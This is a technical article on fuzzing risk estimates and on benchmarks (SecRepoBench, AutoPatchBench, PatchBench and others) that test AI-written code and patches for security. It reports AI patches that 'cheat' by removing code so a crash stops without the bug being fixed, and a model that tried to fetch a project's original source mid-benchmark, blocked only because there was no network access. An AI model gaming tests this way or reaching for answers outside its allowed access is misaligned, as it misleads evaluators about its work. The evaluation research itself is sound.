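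They tested both methods on eight real programs, using AFL++ without coverage guidance. For the database SQLite, the true chance of reaching new code fell to one in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. Their method detected this after 7.2 minutes, while the ordinary Good-Turing estimate took almost six hours. Across the programs, a tester who stopped at a chosen threshold would waste about a seventh as much time with the new method. But the new method still greatly overestimated the chance of finding a bug, because most new behaviour is harmless. In tests on four programs with bugs, its average error ranged from about 40 to 350 times the true risk.

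### Why guided fuzzers break the assumption

The Good-Turing estimate, the rule of three and the table of chances all assume that every input comes from the same random source. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption whenever it adds an input to its corpus, because it then generates new inputs by changing that one too.

The version of the signature check that compares one byte at a time shows the effect. If all four bytes are wrong, the simple fuzzer that changes one byte per try cannot pass the check on its next try. Once it has kept an input with three correct bytes, the chance is 1 in 1,024, so a flaw behind the check has become fairly easy to reach even though the program hasn't changed.

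Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias. ("Greybox" is another term for coverage-guided fuzzing.) The chance of discovering a particular error rises during the run, so estimates designed for unguided fuzzing are consistently and substantially too low. An engineer who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level may need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to actually reach it.

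The rule of three can fail badly when inputs aren't independent, as the `gif2png` experiment shows. If AFL's inputs had been independent, 13 hours without a crash would have limited the failure rate to about three per 13 hours, or fewer than two in the next seven hours. Instead, the median crash count rose by 40. Many of those crashes may have come from the same bug, but a tester who stopped after 13 hours would have missed it.

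Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of estimate that allow for adaptive bias. One counts only what the fuzzer has seen since it last added an input to the corpus. The other keeps a separate record for each input in the corpus and combines the results according to how often the fuzzer selects each one. Lee and Böhme later tested both on guided runs of the same eight programs. On average, the first estimate was about 2,600 times too low and the second about 70 times too high. With Lee and Böhme's own correction, the second was about 33 times too high. An overestimate is safer, since it leads to wasted time instead of false confidence, but none of these estimates is accurate enough to certify a program.

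The rule of three applies to whole fuzzing runs, but not to the inputs within a guided run, because those inputs depend on one another. Separate runs are independent if they start from the same corpus and make their own random choices. If 30 separate 24-hour runs all find no failures, the chance that another such run would find one is at most about 10%, with 95% confidence. This is a modest guarantee for 30 days of processor time. A single clean run provides almost no assurance that another run would also be clean.

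### When to stop

The simplest stopping rules end a run when new finds become rare. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping when the fuzzer reaches fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. Another rule is to stop when the estimated chance that the next execution finds something new falls below a threshold. Lee and Böhme used one in a million as an example when they presented their method in April 2026. At 1,000 executions per second, that threshold still means something new about every 17 minutes.

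A more ambitious approach is to estimate how much code the fuzzer could ever reach and stop the run when nearly all of that code has been reached. Nobody can calculate this total exactly for programs in general. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues observe that an efficient way to do so would solve software verification. Researchers therefore estimate the total with formulas that ecologists use to estimate the number of species in an area. These estimates are hard to check on real programs because nobody knows the true total. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing them on artificial programs whose reachable code is known.

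Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, plan to use such programs to test a rule for when to stop fuzzing. The tester first waits until the number of code elements seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. According to an earlier hypothesis, coverage guidance adds little after that point, so the estimate of the total number of reachable elements should be reliable. The tester then continues until the fuzzer reaches that total. A mathematical argument supports the rule when all elements are equally likely to be reached, which is far from true of real software.

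The plan, published in February 2026 before the experiments, is to fuzz each of ten artificial parsers in 30 week-long runs, extended to two weeks if necessary. The team will also compare AFL++ with and without coverage guidance on real programs. If the hypothesis is right, the two versions should give matching estimates once the counts are equal. Waiting for saturation may be impractical in any case, since earlier work found that almost no real program had clearly reached it after seven days.

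Coverage is also the wrong measure for some kinds of fuzzing. Some differential fuzzers look for the largest difference in resource use between executions. This difference may keep growing after coverage stops. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the statistics of rare extremes to estimate the largest difference from the differences seen so far.

For a project that changes every day, it may be more useful to choose which changes get extra fuzzing. Kato and colleagues built RAISE, a system that uses fuzzing data, such as how much of the changed code the fuzzer covered, to predict how likely a day's changes are to introduce a vulnerability. It then sets the amount of extra fuzzing based on that prediction. They evaluated it on 15 C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, with 15,210 days of changes and 968 vulnerability reports. In a simulation with limited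 fuzzing resources, the most efficient of five strategies needed an average of 91.6 extra fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found, significantly fewer than simple rules that didn't use the predictions.

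## SecRepoBench, which judges generated code by one stored crashing input

Spending a day fuzzing a library is reasonable when people will use it for years. A benchmark may have to judge thousands of pieces of generated code, and a day for each quickly becomes impractical. *SecRepoBench* (Shen, Dilgren et al., 2026) runs each piece on a single crashing input instead of fuzzing it. OSS-Fuzz saved that input when it found a bug in the human-written version of the same code.

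### Turning a repaired bug into a coding task

The bugs come from ARVO, the collection of OSS-Fuzz bugs that researchers can still reproduce. Shen and colleagues kept bugs whose repair changed only one function, and turned each into a task as follows:

1. They find the smallest block of code in the function that contains the developers' repair, and blank it out. If the repair only added a safety check, they blank out some neighbouring code too, because a gap with room for nothing but a check would give the answer away.
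2. GPT-4o drafts a description of what the missing code does, based on both the vulnerable and the repaired versions. A person then removes anything that hints at security.
3. They rename a variable that appears both inside and outside the gap.
4. A model fills the gap. The prompt doesn't mention security.

These projects are all public, so the new variable name makes it harder for a model to reproduce code from its training data. Shen and colleagues found that some models reproduced the developers' code exactly before the renaming, but they found no exact copies afterwards. Renaming can't prevent a model from using the idea behind a repair it learned in training. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026) ran newer models on 36 of the tasks, and 13 of 313 completions reproduced a reference version of the missing block.

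Shen and colleagues compile the whole project with the generated code in place. They count the code as correct if it passes every unit test that the developers' repaired version passes. At least one of those tests has to run the target function, which they checked by adding a print statement to it and looking for the output. They count the code as secure if the program doesn't crash on the stored input. For every task, they confirmed that the original vulnerable code crashes on this input and the repaired code doesn't.

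The need for working unit tests ruled out many projects. Shen and colleagues began with the 40 projects that have the most bugs in ARVO and ended with 27, all in C or C++. These provide 318 tasks and cover 15 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software flaws.

### Three in ten correct answers bring back the bug

Shen and colleagues tested 29 standalone models and 15 agent set-ups, in which a model can explore the project and use tools. A standalone model received the unfinished function and five related functions from the project. Each had one attempt per task.

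| Set-up | Correct | Secure | Correct and secure | Share of correct code that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with o3 | 76.4% | 67.9% | 53.5% | 30% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 79.6% | 66.0% | 51.3% | 36% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% | 66.7% | 50.3% | 32% |
| GPT-5 alone | 54.1% | 61.3% | 39.3% | 27% |
| o3 alone | 47.5% | 51.9% | 32.4% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 52.2% | 46.2% | 31.1% | 40% |

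The last column follows from the first and third. For example, OpenHands with o3 wrote code that passed the unit tests in 76.4% of tasks, but in 22.9% of all tasks its code passed the unit tests and failed the security test. So even for the best agent, about three in ten solutions that passed the unit tests contained a known memory-safety bug.

Agents did much better than models alone, mainly because more of their code was correct. GPT-5 gained 25.5 percentage points in correctness when it worked through OpenHands, but only 4.7 points in security. Among the best agent's correct but insecure solutions, the most common fault was a missing check, followed by a check with the wrong condition. o3 omitted a check in Hunspell, a spell-checker, where the developers' repair compares an index with the length of a word before using the index. o3 left this comparison out both alone and as an agent, although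 the agent could read the code that does the indexing.

The "Secure" column is misleading by itself, because code that does nothing can't overflow a buffer. In 14.4% of tasks, the best agent's code passed the security test but failed the unit tests.

Small differences between set-ups also mean little. The top two are only seven tasks apart, and a model may write secure code on one attempt and insecure code on the next. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared an agent's completions of the same tasks with and without an instruction file that discouraged safety checks. In 30 of 204 pairs, only one completion was secure, and in 15 of those it was the one written without the file. The file therefore had no detectable effect, and the differences look like chance. If one in seven results changed this way on the full benchmark, a second attempt would change the outcome of about 45 tasks.

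### Newer models and the code around the gap

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. An early-2026 copy of the project's leaderboard, *SecRepoBench*, has the same top score of 53.5%.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested models from later in 2026 on similar tasks. They took 20 bugs from CyberGym, blanked out the repaired code and judged each solution by one stored crashing input. They made two versions of each task, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check and one in which it didn't.

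GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 91% of the time when the similar code was secure and 42% of the time when it was insecure. Across five agents, including ones based on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap averaged 35.4 percentage points. A reminder to follow good security practice raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates to 100% and 68%, respectively. The agents often had the knowledge they needed, since three of them identified the bug in about 70% of cases when Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code.

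These scores aren't comparable with SecRepoBench's, because Sun and colleagues ran no unit tests on the C and C++ tasks, treated code as functional if it compiled, and chose bugs for which the project contained similar code. But the experiment shows that a much newer model can still write old memory-safety bugs, and that its score depends heavily on the code it can copy from. It also shows why memorisation remains a concern. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its attempts, and failed only because the test machines had no network access.

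### What "secure" means here

In SecRepoBench, secure code is code that didn't crash on one particular input. This is a low bar, as `greet` shows. Suppose that the stored crashing input is a name of twenty letters and that a model fills the gap like this:

```c
if (strlen(name) > 10)     // the limit should be 7
    return;
strcpy(buffer, name);
```

The function rejects the twenty-letter name, so the program doesn't crash. It still greets "Ada", so a unit test with that name passes. The code is correct and secure by SecRepoBench's rules, but any name of eight, nine or ten letters overflows the eight-byte buffer.

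The generated code may also contain a different bug, such as a use after free, which the stored input is unlikely to trigger. It may even contain the original bug in a form that needs another input. OSS-Fuzz found the stored input by running the old code, so if the new code uses a slightly larger buffer or handles the data in a different order, triggering the same mistake may require a longer or differently arranged file. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the stored tests also work on code written after the tests were made, and point out that other benchmarks make the same assumption.

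The stored input isn't a random sample, so the rule of three doesn't apply to it. Even if it were random, one clean run could rule out only failure rates above 95%.

A crash is much stronger evidence that code is insecure than a clean run is that it's secure. The developers' version doesn't crash on the same input, so the generated code must be at fault. Most of SecRepoBench's mistakes therefore come from accepting insecure code, and 53.5% is best read as an upper limit on how often the best agent's code was both correct and secure. PatchBench, a benchmark of AI-written patches, measures how much such a figure falls when testers use many crashing inputs for each bug.

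A stored input still has the advantage of giving every model the same test, while two fuzzing runs on the same program can find different bugs. It also takes far less computing time than fuzzing. The 44 set-ups produced up to 13,992 pieces of code, and fuzzing each for ten minutes would take one machine 97 days. At 24 hours each, it would take 38 years. Many machines could share the work, but few research groups would pay for that much computing for one table of results.

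*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) runs the stored crashing input and then, instead of fuzzing, looks for additional flaws with Semgrep, a tool that searches code for risky patterns without running it. Because such tools raise false alarms, the benchmark labels flagged code "suspicious" instead of "vulnerable", and counts code as secure only if it passes both checks. The best agent tested, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote correct and secure code in 23.8% of 105 tasks. The tasks are also harder than SecRepoBench's, since the agent has to implement a whole change, often across several files, starting from the version of the project in which a human developer first introduced the bug. The lower score therefore can't be used to estimate how many flaws a single input misses.

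### Fuzzer-made inputs as functional tests

*SeCodePLT* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark, also takes its C and C++ tasks from ARVO. It asks a model to rewrite a vulnerable function or complete part of it. It uses a fuzzer, but only to prepare the tests, which must include checks of whether the new function works.

To make the functional tests, Nie and colleagues run libFuzzer and AFL++ on the repaired program, with the original crashing input as the corpus because it is known to reach the function. The fuzzers produce many variations on that input, and the ones that don't crash the repaired program become the tests. When a model has written its version of the function, they put it into the project, recompile, and run both the original crashing input and the new tests.

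Shen and colleagues object that fuzzers choose inputs to explore edge cases and cause crashes, so these tests measure how robust the code is rather than whether it does its job. This is a serious problem if a program can pass just by not crashing. Nie and colleagues judge patches for crash bugs this way. The bad repair of `greet` that copies none of the name would pass every such test. A developer's unit test normally also specifies the right answer. Differential testing against the repaired program could fix much of this weakness. Chen and colleagues make this kind of comparison in SecureVibeBench, using the projects' own test suites.

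The objection omits one advantage of SecCodePLT's inputs, which is that they test the generated code on many variations of the original crashing input. One of these might be a nine-letter name that crashes the faulty version of `greet`. Nie and colleagues would classify that code as incorrect because it failed a functional test, although the real problem is a security flaw. The tests are also less thorough than fuzzing the generated code directly, because the fuzzers selected the inputs by their coverage of the repaired program and could not search for branches that exist only in the model's version.

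SecCodePLT has more than 5,900 samples in Python, Java, C and C++, covering 44 types of weakness. On the C and C++ tasks, more than half of the code from the best models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini, was incorrect. Repairing vulnerable C and C++ code was harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, but its first patch passed all the tests only 16.2% of the time. Nie and colleagues inspected some of the successful patches by hand and found nearly all of them correct, but they acknowledge that passing the tests doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct.

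Much more recently, Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, tested Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code on the Python tasks and found that between 79.7% and 81.9% of their working code was secure. The figures rose to between 97.1% and 98.5% when the agents had a library of security advice that the researchers' system had developed from each agent's past failures. Guo and colleagues limit their claims to the attacks in the benchmark's tests. Python manages memory automatically, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the agents avoid buffer overflows in C.

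### Fuzzing GPT-4o's code directly

In *Artificial-Intelligence Generated Code Considered Harmful*, Chong, Yao and Neamtiu (2024) fuzzed the generated code itself. They used their system, EXACT, to compare C programs written by GPT-4o with human-written programs from GitHub that do the same jobs. The fuzzing covered 15 common data structures and algorithms, such as linked lists, search trees and sorting.

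For each one, they wrote a harness that reads commands from a file and calls the matching function. For example, the line `insert 10` puts the number 10 into a tree. AFL then changed the file. The harness ignored any command it didn't recognise, so AFL mostly tested unusual values and sequences of valid commands.

AFL crashed 12 of GPT-4o's 15 programs, although all 15 had passed hand-written unit tests that included edge cases such as removing an item from an empty queue. Some of these crashes probably come from inputs that no sensible caller would supply. For example, the graph program reserves memory for a given number of points without checking whether the number is negative. Whether this is a security flaw depends on whether an attacker can control the number.

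Chong and colleagues also concluded that GPT-4o's code crashed more than the human code, with 451 distinct crashes against 364. But these totals cover different sets of programs. Three of the human programs had bugs that prevented fuzzing, so they contributed nothing to the human total, while GPT-4o's versions contributed 117 crashes. Leaving out those three changes the result:

| | GPT-4o | Human |
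|---|---|---|
| Distinct crashes, all available programs | 451 | 364 |
| Distinct crashes, the 12 programs fuzzed in both versions | 334 | 364 |
| Hangs, all available programs | 12 | 6 |
| Hangs, the 12 programs fuzzed in both versions | 11 | 6 |

On the programs that can be compared fairly, GPT-4o's code had 8% fewer crashes, though it still hung more often. Even this comparison is unreliable, because AFL's count of distinct crashes can be far higher than the number of bugs, as the cxxfilt experiment showed. Chong and colleagues report that GPT-4o's program for AVL trees, a type of search tree, was an exact copy of the human one. AFL nevertheless counted 58 crashes in one copy and 64 in the other, so a difference of that size can arise between identical programs.

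Counting crashes may also penalise careful programmers. The human-written graph program uses an `assert`, a check that stops the program if a condition is false, to reject a negative number of points. A fuzzer normally records such a stop as a crash. AFL found 40 crashes in the human-written program and 25 in GPT-4o's, which lacked the check.

Other parts of the study give clearer evidence for running generated code with a good oracle. Chong and colleagues submitted GPT-4o's solutions for 202 programming exercises to LeetCode, a practice site that compiles submissions with AddressSanitizer. Twelve solutions failed with errors such as buffer overflows and integer overflows, and Clang's static analyser had missed eight of them. GPT-4o also wrote a version of SHA-1, a standard function that computes a fingerprint of data, that compiled but gave the wrong answer for every test input.

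### Giving risky programs more fuzzing time

Chong and colleagues had to write their harnesses by hand. In *SAFuzz*, Yang, Inani and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write harnesses and help decide how long to fuzz each program. They tested their system on Java solutions to 96 problems from CSES, a collection of programming exercises.

The model reads the problem and the solution, then writes a harness that produces only inputs the problem allows. If a list may contain up to a million numbers, for example, the harness stays within that limit but often tries very long lists. The harness reports a failure if the program crashes, takes too long, gives different answers to the same input, or shows signs of integer overflow, such as a negative result from adding positive numbers. If the harness doesn't compile, the model corrects it, as in Google's system for OSS-Fuzz.

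SAFuzz then estimates how likely each program is to have a bug. It uses six standard measures of the program's size and complexity, plus eight risk scores from the language model, including one for whether the algorithm is too slow for the largest inputs. Programs with an estimated probability below 0.3 get no fuzzing, and the rest share the available time in proportion to their estimates. With 120 seconds available for three programs with estimates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the first gets 80 seconds, the second 40 and the third none. SAFuzz also stops fuzzing a program early if its coverage stops growing.

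Yang and colleagues had a model write 12 solutions to each problem, with six of the 12 prompts deliberately encouraging a bug, for example by suggesting an inefficient algorithm. They used half of the solutions to train the system that predicts risk and the other half, 576 programs, to test it. Of these 576 programs, 336 had bugs according to the problems' official tests.

| Method | Bugs found | Share of bugs | Minutes |
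|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests written by a model | 163 | 48.6% | 68.6 |
| Equal fuzzing time for every program | 245 | 72.9% | 336.5 |
| GreenFuzz, which predicts risk from code measurements alone | 232 | 69.1% | 242.9 |
| SAFuzz | 226 | 67.3% | 141.3 |
| Model-written unit tests, then SAFuzz | 267 | 79.5% | 148.1 |

SAFuzz took less than half as long as equal fuzzing and found 19 fewer bugs. It skipped 231 programs, 33 of which were faulty. That trade-off may be acceptable for programming exercises, but it would be a poor one for security-critical code, where a program that looks safe can contain a serious flaw. Combining fuzzing with unit tests worked best because the unit tests caught wrong answers that didn't cause any of the failures the harness detects.

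SAFuzz fuzzed each program for only about 25 seconds. Yang and colleagues tried limits from 2 to 90 seconds per program and found that the benefit of extra time levelled off. This is plausible for the bugs they were looking for, mainly timeouts, running out of memory and recursing too deeply. A slow algorithm is slow on almost any large input, so a fuzzer that tries large inputs will expose it quickly. The same limits would be far too short to find a memory error that only one input in ten million triggers. Java also checks every array access, so it catches out-of-range indexes without a sanitizer.

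Yang and colleagues counted a program as faulty only if it failed the official tests, so any real bug that SAFuzz found but those tests missed would have counted as a false alarm. This makes their results less relevant to code that has already passed its tests.

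## AutoPatchBench, which fuzzes AI-written patches for ten minutes

AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in April 2025, tests whether an AI-written patch still fails on other inputs or breaks something that used to work. Rerunning a single stored crashing input can't show either problem. An AI system receives a C or C++ program with a known crash and writes a patch. Meta then fuzzes the patched program for ten minutes and uses a debugger to compare it with the version the developers repaired.

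The benchmark has 136 bugs from ARVO, the collection of reproducible OSS-Fuzz bugs. Meta kept a bug only if the crash recurred reliably and produced a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program crashed. The developers' version also had to get through a fuzzing run without a new crash. If a patched version crashes during fuzzing, the patch is probably the cause, though the run on the developers' version may have missed an old bug by chance.

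For its own experiment, Meta used AutoPatchBench-Lite, a subset of 113 bugs whose cause lies within a single function. (The instructions for running the benchmark, Meta's *AutoPatch*, list 142 bugs in the full set and 120 in the Lite version, so the released files don't quite match the experiment.)

### Four checks

A patch counts as correct if it passes four checks in order:

1. The patched program builds.
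2. It no longer crashes on the original crashing input.
3. Ten minutes of fuzzing, with the harness that originally found the bug, produce no crash.
4. On inputs collected by fuzzing, a debugger finds the same program state as in the version with the reference patch.

Meta tested the models with a simple patch generator. It sends the model the stack trace and the source code of every function in the trace, then prompts the model to rewrite one of these functions. If the patched program doesn't build or still crashes, the generator returns the error message and prompts the model again. After five failed steps, it starts a new conversation. Meta capped retries at ten.

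The generator keeps trying until a patch builds and stops the crash, then submits that patch, so one would expect a high success rate on those two checks. Fuzzing and the debugger comparison come only afterwards, and the model can't try again if the patch fails either one.

Fuzzing can catch a patch that blocks the saved input and little else. A fuzzer running with AddressSanitizer on the faulty version of `greet` that let names of eight to ten letters through would probably try such a name within seconds.

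Ten minutes is still too short to rule out the rarer flaws. The fuzzer also explores the whole program instead of focusing on the repaired bug. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a run rarely produces more crashing inputs for that bug.

The ten-minute limit is presumably meant to save computing time. Meta recommends a computer with 80 or more processors, and an evaluation can still take up to eight hours once the programs have been built. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, which adapts the larger suite that includes AutoPatchBench, left out its own patching task in April 2026 because the prototype could not build and test a patch.

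### Where the debugger looks

Comparing two patched programs is harder than it sounds, because the model may have repaired a different function from the developers. Suppose that `greet` is part of a larger program:

```
main
└── handle_request
    ├── read_name    the model's patch shortens long names here
    └── greet        the developers' patch copies at most seven letters
```

Both repairs prevent the overflow, but `greet` receives a shortened name in one version and the full name in the other. Comparing the versions inside `greet` would be unfair, so the comparison has to come after both repairs have taken effect.

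Meta's script therefore records the call stack each time the program enters a patched function. It pairs the stacks from the model's version with those from the developers' version and finds the deepest function they share, the lowest common ancestor, which here is `handle_request`. The script then compares the arguments, local variables and return values in that function's caller, `main`. If both patches change the same function, that function is the common ancestor, and the script compares the values in its caller. Either way, the two repairs may work differently internally as long as the rest of the program receives the same result.

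The script controls the debugger LLDB and repeats the comparison on many inputs from the fuzzer. Some values, such as random numbers and memory addresses, can change from run to run regardless of the patch, so Meta runs each input three times and ignores any value that varies.

This doesn't remove build identifiers, which are the same in every run of one version but differ between versions. Meta therefore also drops every field whose name contains "build" or "time". That rule would drop a field called `timeout` too, so the comparison couldn't detect a patch that set the wrong timeout.

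If the analysis times out on both versions, Meta treats their behaviour as the same. For some bugs, the versions could not be compared on the original crashing input because the developers' version never reached the debugger's breakpoint. Meta doesn't say how many bugs this affected.

A wrong patch can also pass because its error doesn't show up in the values the debugger inspects. For example, the bad repair of `greet` copies none of the name, but the function returns nothing, so the variables in `main` could be identical in both versions even though the printed greetings differ.

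The opposite mistake is also possible, because a correct patch may differ from the reference, for example when the developers changed unrelated behaviour in the same repair. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews a case in which a tool called PatchDiff compared 877 patches for ordinary software bugs with their reference patches and flagged 260 for suspicious differences. People examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

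### From 73 patches to five

Every model Meta tested produced a patch that built and stopped the original crash for about 60% of the 113 bugs. After fuzzing and the debugger comparison, only about 5–11% of the bugs (roughly 6 to 12) still had a passing patch. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 61.1% to 5.3%, or from 69 patches to six. The models' confidence intervals overlapped, so Meta drew no conclusion about which was best.

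To find out whether the debugger comparison could be trusted, Meta asked security experts to judge some of the patches that Llama 4 Maverick had written. This gives a count for each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 113 |
| Patches that built and stopped the original crash | 73 |
| Patches that passed ten minutes of fuzzing and went to the experts | 44 |
| Of those 44, patches that passed the debugger comparison | 12 |
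| Of those 12, patches that the experts accepted | 5 |

Meta says it selected the 44 from the pool of 73 but doesn't say outright that they were all the patches that passed fuzzing. They probably were, since 12 of 113 is 10.6%, which matches the top of the range Meta reports for patches passing every check. If so, fuzzing eliminated 29 of the 73 patches, or 40%. That is a useful result for ten minutes per patch, but fuzzing still left more bad patches than it removed.

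(The number 44 appears in Meta's post with another meaning as well. The model produced 44 of its 73 patches on the first attempt, and the match is a coincidence.)

The experts judged all 44 patches by comparing them with the developers' repairs:

| | Passed the comparison | Failed the comparison | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by experts | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Rejected by experts | 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Total | 12 | 32 | 44 |

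Of the 44 patches, 39 were wrong even though each one built, stopped the original crash and passed ten minutes of fuzzing. Passing the fuzzing run was very weak evidence that a patch was correct.

Meta reports that the debugger comparison agreed with the experts 84.1% of the time. Rejecting every patch would have agreed with them 88.6% of the time, because only five of the 44 patches were right. A more informative result is that the comparison removed 32 of the 39 bad patches and none of the good ones. Anyone reviewing the patches by hand would have had 12 to read instead of 44.

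Seven of the 12 patches that passed all the checks were still wrong. Meta also proposes training models with the benchmark's tools as a reward signal, but on these patches, more than half of the rewards would have gone to incorrect repairs. Rewarding a patch just for building and stopping the crash would be far worse.

### Why a longer run would not have helped much

Meta doesn't list the experts' reasons for rejecting each patch. But in 32 of the 39 cases the debugger also found a different program state, which suggests that most of these patches changed what the program does. A longer run might have exposed memory errors in some of the 39, but a fuzzer that looks only for crashes can't detect the loss of a feature, however long it runs.

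Meta calls some of the patches "cheating" because they stopped the crash by removing or altering code without fixing the underlying bug. This happened more often when the generator prompted the model to try again within the same conversation. Meta also found that the number of bugs with a patch kept rising up to the tenth attempt, and took this as a sign that more retries could improve results. The cheating weakens that inference, because extra attempts produce more patches that stop the crash, but Meta doesn't report how many of the later ones were correct.

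One example of a repair that loses behaviour comes from the programming language PHP, whose `range()` function returns a list of the values between two limits. If one limit was a fractional number and the other was an array, the function treated the array as text and crashed. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares two repairs. PHP's developers corrected the condition that sorted the inputs by type. An AI system instead added a check, just before the point of the crash, that stops the function with an error message unless both limits are text.

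Both repairs stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP also allows a number and a piece of text together, so `range(9.9, '0')` should convert the text to a number and count down from 9.9 to 0.9. The AI system's version rejects this call with an error message. A fuzzer would miss the mistake because the program doesn't crash. The developers added a test for this call when they fixed the bug, and it catches the mistake.

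Yu and colleagues collected 209 bugs whose repairs came with such new tests and ran three AI repair systems on them. Of the patches that stopped the crash and passed the older tests, more than 40% failed the new ones. A little over 70% of the patches that passed the new tests were equivalent to the developers' repair, and the rest still had problems such as poor performance.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, checked whether newer models do better. They gave three generations of Claude the same 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust:

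| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the older tests | Passed the developers' new test | Stopped the crash but failed the new test, as a share of those that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The newest model does better on every measure except the older tests, where the models score nearly the same, but about a third of its apparently successful patches still fail. Meta suggests that patch generators run a project's existing tests before submitting a patch. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it would have caught few of these failures. Not every failing patch is bad, however, because a developer's test can be too narrow and reject a reasonable alternative.

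Manual review of patches from the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities, gave similar results. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) reports that 20 of 53 patches by the coding agent Claude Code passed every automatic check but were wrong. One patch to an image decoder stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges, where each pixel's colour depends on its neighbours. Among the more accurate systems in the contest, 16–21% of patches were wrong. Those systems tended to use several crashing inputs, fuzz the program after patching it, or have a language model review the result, so extra checking probably helps.

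### Small numbers and old models

Meta calls its experiment preliminary and says it was not meant as a statistically rigorous comparison of models. The expert review covered 44 patches from one model and one simple generator. If they were a random sample of such patches, the true share of correct ones could plausibly be between about 4% and 25%. Even at 25%, most patches with a clean run would be wrong.

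The perfect record on good patches is much less certain, because there were only five. A comparison that wrongly rejected 45% of good patches would still have a 5% chance of accepting all five. The experts also judged patches against the developers' repair, as the debugger comparison did, so both might have rejected a correct but unusual patch, and comparing their verdicts would not reveal the mistake.

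The scores are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the generator could change only a function that appeared in the stack trace. Meta noted that the mistake often happens earlier, in a function that has already finished by the time the program crashes, and suggested using an agent that can search the code. Agents now do this routinely, and the best one tested in *PatchBench* solved 59.2% of the tasks when its patches were checked for both security and behaviour.

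## PatchBench, which tests AI-written patches with many crashing inputs

mruby, a small interpreter for the programming language Ruby, works in two stages. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions called bytecode, and its virtual machine carries them out. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments, the compiler passes them one by one. With 15 or more, it packs them into an array and passes the array. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to decide which of the two to expect.

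The two stages handled one kind of assignment inconsistently. The compiler should have started packing arguments into an array at 13 ordinary arguments, because a keyword argument and the assigned value brought the total to 15, but one line compared the count with 14. With 15 arguments, the virtual machine then tried to read them from an array and used an ordinary value as the array's address. AddressSanitizer reported an out-of-bounds read in the virtual machine, but the mistake behind this flaw, CVE-2022-1276, was in the compiler, where mruby's developers fixed it.

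An AI agent patched the virtual machine instead. It added a check at the point of the crash to make sure the value is an array. This stops the reported crash, but the bug remains, as Shen and colleagues explain in their paper on PatchBench. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way without this check, so a similar assignment can still cause an out-of-bounds read. Also, if the first argument is an array, the check passes, and the virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list. The program then continues with the wrong arguments and reports no error.

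PatchBench tests patches with additional crashing inputs, which could expose the unguarded routines. It also compares outputs, which is the only way to reveal the wrong arguments.

AI agents often patch code at the point of the crash. On an older benchmark of 300 bugs, which tests each patch with the original crashing input, the coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks. About 81% of its patches changed a function in the crash's stack trace. Developers had fixed 92 of the bugs outside those functions, yet 64% of the agent's patches for these bugs changed a function in the trace and still passed.

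### Signs of memorised patches

The repairs for those 300 bugs are public, so a model may have seen them in training. To look for copies, Shen and colleagues developed DiffBLEU, which scores how closely a patch matches the developers' own:

```
0.3 × matching sequences of code
+ 0.3 × the same, with extra weight on keywords
+ 0.2 × matching code structure around the change
+ 0.2 × matching flow of data around the change
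```

The score excludes comments and the wording of error messages, and treats added and removed lines separately. Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. On 100 patches that three researchers labelled by hand, this threshold gave no false positives, and 1.1% of the patches below it were close matches.

| Model | Memorised patches, model alone | Memorised patches, model as an agent |
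|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% |

This evidence doesn't establish that the models memorised the developers' patches. There are few sensible ways to add a missing bounds check, so two programmers may independently write the same one. The agents could also read the whole project and run the program, so they may have matched the developers more often because they understood the bugs better. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check the models' training data.

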